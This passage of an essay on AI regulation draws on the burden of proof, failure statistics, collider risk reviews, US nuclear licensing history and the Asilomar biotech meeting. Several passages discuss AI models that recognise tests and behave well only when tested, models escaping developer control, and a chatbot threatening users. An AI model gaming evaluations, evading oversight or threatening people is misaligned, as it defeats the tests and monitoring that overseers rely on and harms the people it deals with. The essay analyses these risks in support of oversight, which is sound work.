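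Law & Liberty's essay attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle. The usual complaint is that the principle counts the harm an innovation might do and ignores the harm it might prevent. Since blocking AI could also cost lives, the principle seems to forbid that too. This is a good objection to applying the principle to every conceivable risk, but it has less force when one mistake is much easier to undo than the other. A society that delays a useful system can still build it later, though too late for those who died in the meantime, whereas it cannot undo a permanent loss of control of AI. The strict burden of proof then follows from the size of L and the value of waiting, so it doesn't need a separate principle.

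Another objection is that anyone could stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, because a mugger could demand a wallet by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, and answers the objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a more general answer in *Probing the Improbable*. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. For AI, researchers can describe ways a capable model might escape control, but there is no similar account of how leaving the model unbuilt would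 cause the same disaster.

### What a run of successes proves

A developer might try to meet a strict standard by testing a system many times. If the true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

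A short run of successes proves very little. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the case to warn against trusting a clean record. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Even the 24 flights the whole shuttle fleet had made before the accident are compatible with a rate of up to about 12%.

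Testers can run an AI model 30,000 times in an afternoon, but the rule also assumes that the trials are representative of real use, and this assumption fails. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them. Then only 300 of 30,000 successful trials carry any information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the testers would not know which ones. The bound is therefore 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

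Trials of an AI model may not be independent, since thousands of variations on one scenario may all miss the same flaw. For the worst outcomes, representative trials would require giving a very capable model real opportunities to take control, and one failure could be irreversible. Developers have to rely instead on arguments about why the model would not fail.

### Particle colliders

Physicists have already had to argue, without being able to test it first, that an experiment would not destroy the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to open a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had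 consumed the Earth.

Two groups of physicists, one including Wit Busza and the other Arnon Dar, reviewed the danger in 1999 and 2000. Both had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk.

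In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to what the reviewers considered safe. Dar and colleagues had described a bound of 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year run as "safe and stringent". With 6 billion people alive, a risk of that size means 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the experiment would clearly never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues had seen "a comfortable margin of error" in a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which would allow 600,000 expected deaths.

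After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have them reauthorised.

An upper bound can be far above the true risk, which Kent stressed might well be zero. Busza and colleagues also considered the theoretical arguments compelling on their own. Kent objected that physicists and administrators had chosen the standard themselves and made it far less strict than standards used elsewhere. British radiation rules did not accept a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to the whole population, they would require the risk of catastrophe to be well below 1 in a million billion per year. Kent conceded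 that the benefits of physics might justify a looser limit, but said the laboratory should then have argued that the risk was worth taking instead of calling it negligible. He wanted people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on acceptable limits before it took place.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider, this time mainly about microscopic black holes. Opponents sued, but a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order, Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint, and earlier suits against Brookhaven had also failed. None of these courts set a numerical limit on the risk, so the decision stayed with the laboratories and the governments that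 funded them.

Ord and colleagues found a further problem, which affects any argument for a very small risk. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the disaster happens, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the report's estimate and nearly all of the total risk. Further calculation within the same argument would hardly reduce that total.

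A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues' argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a total chance of about 0.3%. The Brookhaven review contained a flaw that none of the reviewers had noticed. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still found a very low risk.

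A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several arguments that would fail for different reasons. CERN's physicists made three arguments that microscopic black holes would not be dangerous. First, they argued that the black holes would evaporate. Second, they argued that any that did not evaporate would also keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. Third, they argued that any that were both stable and neutral would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any one of these arguments, but still insufficient for stakes so high.

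AI developers have much more reason than particle physicists to doubt their safety arguments, although they do not claim risks as low as 1 in a billion. A safety case might put the risk of losing control at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and a 5% risk of losing control if it does, the total risk is about 0.5%, or 50 times the stated figure. A regulator that read only the conclusion would miss nearly all of that risk. It would learn more by asking whether the developer's tests, monitoring and analysis of the model's weights could all fail for the same reason.

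### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open while learning more, applies to both choices because a bad law can be hard to repeal, although repealing one is usually easier than recovering control of AI.

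Some politicians, investors and researchers want strong evidence of danger before governments restrict AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence and science. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. This is reasonable for policies that would be harmful if mistaken, but it puts the burden of proof on those who see a danger.

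Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened. Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they object that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

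Their own proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which covers how they go about it. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but not a duty to register models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments, because these duties produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that the worst result of applying one too widely is some unnecessary paperwork. This underestimates the burden of the heavier measures, since a thorough outside assessment takes time and requires access to valuable secrets, but that burden is small compared with that of a ban.

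The two sides have moved closer on these measures. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as respond to it, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Newsom's veto, also favours disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. People still disagree about what to do until the evidence arrives. A duty to report test results does not settle whether next month's training run should go ahead, and if nobody has the power to stop the run, the results may come too late to affect it.

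### Numerical limits on AI risk

Regulators can decide in advance how strong the evidence must be by setting a numerical limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures of an aircraft occur less than once per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators also use numerical goals. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies typically do not set such numbers. Most of their frameworks instead name capabilities, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), such phrases identify the right concern but are too imprecise for consistent enforcement.

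Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines. If each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on the market, every release can add only a little risk while the total keeps rising.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes two ways to use a numerical limit on risk. A developer could estimate a model's risk and compare it with the limit, or it could use the limit beforehand to decide which capabilities require which safeguards. Direct comparison is simpler to state but depends on an estimate that may be badly wrong. Capabilities are easier to measure, but someone still has to estimate how much risk each one creates.

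The limits proposed for AI so far are much looser than those for aircraft. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an illustrative limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a company that must keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. A steady 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, or about 30% for three companies that are each at the limit and whose risks are independent. Such a limit might still be better than the alternative, but few people would guess from "1%" how much risk it allows.

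Critics doubt that anyone can produce meaningful estimates to compare with a limit. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data for calibrating predictions about the risk from highly capable AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that risk managers often have to work with contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are sound. A rough estimate can show that a risk is far above 1 in a billion, but it cannot reliably distinguish 0.5% from 2%, which a 1% limit would require.

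In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) hopes that AI can improve the estimates. He proposes that an outside agency build several forecasting models and give them access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each model would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the following months, and a high forecast would trigger regulation. The agency could check the models' accuracy on minor incidents, which happen often enough to score, but not on loss of control. Forecasting models built on frontier models might also share the flaws of the models they assess.

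Someone must also choose the risk threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies cannot do this alone, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. Someone must also decide what to do when assessors disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. Suppose three assessors put a model's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The middle estimate is below a 1% limit, but the average is about 3.5%. If the authority has no reason to trust one assessor more than another, an expected-value calculation should use the average, and the model fails.

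## Nuclear licensing from 1946 to 2026

Since the 1950s, American regulators have had to decide whether private companies may build nuclear reactors whose safety nobody could prove in advance. The main evidence has changed from engineers' judgement to calculated probabilities, and Congress has moved that decision from one agency to another.

### From state monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave the government ownership of nuclear fuel and of the plants that produced or used it. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes the fight over the bill as largely about whether civilians or the military would run the agency. No company could own a reactor, so nobody had to decide how much proof of safety to require from companies.

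The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. Before a reactor could operate, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that it would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". That is still the legal test. Congress did not define adequate protection numerically and left the AEC to decide what it required. Congress also wanted a nuclear industry, so the AEC had to promote reactors as well as judge their safety.

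The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had little evidence for judging reactors. In 1956 Rogers McCullough, who chaired its outside safety advisers, told Congress that there were "no standards by which we can judge reactors" yet. He attributed the good record so far to careful design and operation, plus "a good deal of luck". Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage, and companies wanted the government to cover more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public money and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million. According to Mazuzan and Walker, a congressional staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

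### How a reactor gets its licence

The original procedure, which is still available, has two main steps, a construction permit and an operating licence:

1. The company applies for a construction permit. It describes the site, a preliminary design and the accidents that might happen.
2. The regulator's staff review the application. So does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, which reports to the regulator in public.
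3. The regulator holds a public hearing, even if nobody objects. People with an interest in the outcome can apply to take part and challenge the evidence.
4. If the regulator grants the permit, the company builds the reactor while inspectors check the work.
5. The company applies for an operating licence with the final design and a fuller safety analysis. The staff review it again, and people whom the plant would affect can request another hearing.
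6. With the licence, the operators load fuel and raise the power in stages.

A company using this procedure can finish a plant without knowing whether it will be allowed to operate the plant. In 1989 the regulator added a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Under this licence, the regulator settles most questions about the design and site before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before the operators load fuel.

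According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), both procedures mainly suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water. A third procedure, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as open to a wider range of technologies and optional, so a company can still choose either of the older procedures. Part 53 focuses on how safely a reactor must perform and gives designers more freedom in how to achieve that.

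### The Fermi 1 reactor

The first contested licence raised the question of whether a company could start building a reactor before showing that it would be safe to run. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Six weeks before the application, part of the core of a much smaller government breeder had melted during an experiment in Idaho.

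The advisory committee reviewed the plan in June. It knew of nothing showing that the reactor would be unsafe at that site, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would be safe. The members disagreed about how likely further experiments were to provide that assurance in time. Harvey Brooks of Harvard was about 95% confident that they would, and he put some colleagues' confidence at only 50%. He still regretted that nobody had built a prototype, because new technologies always bring surprises, many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

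The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about the unsolved problems but were more hopeful of solving them. On 1 August, three commissioners voted to grant a conditional construction permit. Thomas Murray voted against it, because the committee had not changed its view. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

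Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. They were concerned about safety, but organised labour also favoured publicly owned nuclear power, and leading Democrats encouraged the challenge in an election year. In 1960 an appeals court set the permit aside, holding that the AEC had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation.

The Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To grant a construction permit, the AEC needed only enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of the same general type could run safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until later, because the technology was changing fast and engineers might solve problems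 during construction. The company was investing at its own risk, and all sides accepted that the AEC could not consider that investment when deciding on the operating licence.

Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought that once the company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. He wrote, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'."

The company started the reactor in August 1963 and kept it at very low power until the AEC granted a high-power licence in December 1965. In June 1966 the sodium leaving some of the fuel was unusually hot, and in August it was hotter still. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that the operators suspected faulty instruments. They moved four fuel assemblies to test this, then restarted the reactor in October. The next day, radiation alarms sounded and they shut it down. Two assemblies had partly melted. NRC's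 *Fermi*, a summary by today's nuclear regulator, records no abnormal release to the environment. The reactor restarted almost four years later, and the company decided in 1972 to close it for good.

Loose sheets of zirconium, a heat-resistant metal, had blocked the flow of sodium. The sheets lined metal cones that the designers had added late to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown, so that it could not collect and restart the nuclear reaction. The advisory committee had raised that danger in 1956. The accident therefore came from a safety device, and from the sort of trivial detail that Brooks had warned about. Touran (2022) dates the part's installation to 1959, two years after the permit hearings, so the hearings could not have examined it.

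### Whether sunk costs influenced the operating licence

By the time the AEC considered letting Fermi 1 run, the company had built most of a plant that TIME's *Nuclear Energy* valued at $85 million. The published decisions don't show that the commissioners took the money into account. They also moved cautiously. The advisory committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962) considered a request to run the reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, 0.5% of what its first load of fuel could produce. The later accident does not prove that the AEC was biased, since an impartial agency might also have missed the loose sheet of metal that caused it.

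Even an unbiased agency can decide differently once money has been spent on a reactor. Suppose a reactor would bring benefits of 100, cost 85 to build and cause an expected 30 in harm from accidents. Before construction, the project is worth 100 − 85 − 30 = −15, and an agency that weighs costs against benefits should refuse it. Once the company has spent the 85, letting the reactor run is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and the same agency should approve it, even though the expected harm is still 30. So when an agency permits construction, it gives up much of its power to refuse operation later, if it plans to make that decision by weighing costs and benefits.

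A reactor must meet a fixed safety standard however much the company has already spent. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Officials can still feel pressure to interpret a vague standard generously, but they do not always give in. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the work. The board reversed its decision that October after more hearings.

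### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Fermi 1 damaged the AEC's reputation as a judge of safety. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. In 1957 Congress instead passed a milder reform that gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required more hearings.

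The AEC continued to both license and promote nuclear power for another 17 years, an arrangement that a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a "statutory conflict of interest". At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the government's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind the AEC's standards. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and another agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

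After the split, the NRC's officials no longer had to make nuclear power succeed as part of their job. The NRC is still not fully independent, because the president appoints its commissioners, Congress sets its budget, and much of its technical information comes from the companies it regulates.

### Calculating the risk of an accident

In the early years, engineers imagined the worst accident they considered credible and checked that the plant could withstand it. This method gave no estimate of how likely accidents were, and it left out any accident the engineers did not consider credible. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to calculate the probability of accidents that had never happened.

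They started with something that could go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree that branched wherever a safety system might work or fail. A second diagram, a fault tree, traced each system's failure back to pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes. Engineers had records of how often many of those parts failed. For one path through the tree, the calculation is

P(release) = P(pipe breaks) × P(cooling fails | pipe breaks) × P(containment fails | pipe breaks and cooling fails).

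The containment is the strong building around the reactor, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, cooling fails after one in 100 of those breaks, and the containment fails after one in 10 of those cooling failures, a release along this path happens once in a million years. Analysts repeat this for thousands of paths and add up the results.

The most common mistake in such a calculation is to treat failures as independent. If whatever disables the cooling also disables the containment half the time, the third number is one half instead of a tenth, and the risk is five times as high. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

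The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary for the public compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and found that it had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

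Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A misleading light suggested the valve had closed, and the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, but no one had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island about it.

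American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 years in total. If a core melted only once in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. That is a reason to doubt the figure, though one accident is not enough to show how wrong it was. The accident also supported Rasmussen's method. His team had found that small leaks and human mistakes accounted for much of the danger, while regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes. After 1979 the NRC used such analysis much more, mainly to find a plant's weakest points.

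### The 1986 safety goals

In 1986 the NRC published two safety goals for people living near a nuclear plant. Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

| Cause of death | Risk from other causes, per year | NRC goal for a nuclear plant, per year |
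|---|---|---|
| Accident | about 5 in 10,000 | about 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer | about 2 in 1,000 | about 2 in 1 million |

Engineers cannot easily check figures like these directly, so the NRC also adopted a working target of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For 100 reactors, that allows an average of one such accident a century.

These goals are not licence conditions. A reactor can provide adequate protection, the legal minimum, without meeting them, and the NRC has never expressed that minimum as a number. Without a number, officials have room for judgement where the calculations are weak, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether the standard has changed.

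### Whether licensing stifled nuclear power

Critics of the NRC argue that it made reactors too expensive to build. After Three Mile Island, it ordered many changes, some to plants already under construction, and crews had to redo finished work while interest on the loans mounted. Many plants that opened in the late 1980s had taken more than ten years to build, compared with about six for earlier ones. The NRC's caution also led to deaths from air pollution, because utilities often burned coal instead.

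Defenders of regulation reply that the market for reactors had weakened before the accident. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, but afterwards it grew less than half as fast, and interest rates rose. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Regulation may have added to some of these, so the study does not rule out the NRC as a partial cause.

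Nuclear projects can also run late and over budget after the regulator approves them. The NRC granted combined licences for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. On this evidence, licensing made nuclear power slower to build and more expensive, especially when requirements changed during construction, but it did not cause the industry's decline by itself.

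### The 2025 executive order and the new rules

President Donald Trump sided with the critics. His Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, decide on new reactors within 18 months and consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. This restores part of the promotional role that Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

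Part 53, the new licensing procedure, followed in March 2026, but the order was only one of its origins. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) traces it to a 2019 law that gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to complete it. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a further 553-page proposal in July, and the NRC proposed another broad set of changes in September.

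In October the NRC decided to let companies support an application with test results from reactors built for the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. This saves work, but the burden of proof stays with the applicants. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and their own that could affect safety.

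A rule announced in November could weaken outside scrutiny. It focuses the advisory committee's reviews on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, and a design as new as Fermi 1 would presumably still qualify. But the committee may now miss an unrecognized flaw in a familiar design. Supporters see the reforms as overdue. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* calls the new procedure a critical milestone for faster deployment. It is too early to judge the reforms' effect on safety, and a few years without an accident would not settle the question, since serious accidents are rare.

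A deadline also limits how much evidence a regulator can gather. If a serious question is still open after 18 months, the NRC must either refuse the reactor or accept more doubt than it otherwise would. Officials have a reason to accept the doubt when the president has told them to speed up approvals and can dismiss them.

### International control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest and inspect them all. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once the system was working.

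The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, the reverse of the order Baruch proposed. It also refused to give up its veto or admit inspectors on his terms. Either order would have required one side to take a risk before the other, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, using measurements, cameras and seals. The agency does not license reactors, and each country remains responsible for the safety of its own. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden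 a weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. The agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might grow. Companies would at first only notify their governments of very large training runs. Later they would also have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they would need approval before starting. An international agency would check that countries enforced these rules, and those that failed to would be barred from importing the most advanced AI chips.

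An agency modelled on the IAEA could find out whether someone was training a large model in secret, but not whether an openly declared model was safe, which is the harder problem for AI. Belfield's proposal therefore depends on the national regulators who would approve each training run. It also has the Baruch Plan's problem of who goes first, although countries that need foreign chips would have a practical reason to join.

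### What carries over to AI

Staged permission suits AI in one respect, because evidence about a model improves as it moves from plans to training to use. A regulator could first allow a new model only a few users and limited access to other computers, then expand both as results came in, much as reactor operators raise power in steps. The Supreme Court could treat reactor construction as a safe first step because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but an AI model can act while its developer is still training or testing it, as Hugging Face discovered. The first permission therefore has to cover the dangers of training. It should also state which results would stop the project, because a finished model, like a finished reactor, will look cheap to use.

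The case for an independent regulator applies to AI almost unchanged. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race has the same conflict of interest the AEC had, and the 2025 order shows that a later president can revive that conflict without merging any agencies.

Public hearings and published expert advice would help too. The AEC's advisers had serious doubts about Fermi 1, but the governor of Michigan, where it was to be built, could not read their advice. Some evidence about AI, such as a working method of attack, would have to stay secret, but a regulator could still publish how far its experts disagreed and why. Hearings also need opponents who can afford experts. The unions that opposed Fermi 1 had lawyers, a physicist to advise them and powerful allies in Congress, but most people living near a reactor had no such help.

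Rasmussen's calculations would be much harder to repeat for AI. A valve has a known job and a record of failures, but the weights of an AI model are not separate parts with known failure rates to multiply. The model may also recognise when it is being tested. Event trees can still help a developer ask whether its monitoring and other safeguards would fail together. But most of the numbers in them would be guesses, and nobody could verify compliance with a limit such as the NRC's one damaged core in 10,000 years. The proposed limit of 1% a month on the existential risk from an AI company allows more than a thousand times that probability, for a far worse outcome.

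Nuclear control also depends on material that is scarce and hard to make. Belfield argues that advanced chips are even easier to control, because only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making them, while export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He accepts that the argument weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power or to spread training over many sites. Control over chips also matters most before and during training, because a finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

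## Permission for research in biotechnology

The closest precedent for requiring permission to train an AI model comes from biotechnology, where scientists and governments have had to decide whether anyone should create some organisms at all. Regulators of medicines mostly decide whether a company may sell a product that already exists. A nuclear reactor needs rare fuel and a large site, but a biologist can make a new organism in one room from common materials, and the organism may multiply if it escapes.

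### The voluntary halt of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from different sources at particular points, then joining the pieces. They put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York telephoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the experiment.

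By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

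No law backed the request, yet Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed it. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, the signatories included some of its inventors, and the halt was due for review at a meeting early the next year. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how entrepreneurs were becoming interested, but no company yet had a product to protect. AI companies that agreed to stop would give up far more, and each would have to trust its rivals to stop too.

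### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the halt. Berg chose the final list of participants, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers spoke about liability and regulation. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson records that the participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

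The range of expertise was narrow too, since most participants studied genes rather than epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked one panel which members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria. In Fredrickson's account, the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such evidence, and similar reasoning led experts to dismiss the main hazard two years later. With more specialists in infectious disease, the meeting might have produced looser rules.

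The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement and put it to the participants in the morning. Only four or five voted against it. One was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the halt to end without such detailed restrictions. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that precautions match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. Most experiments could resume with suitable safeguards, but a few had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs.

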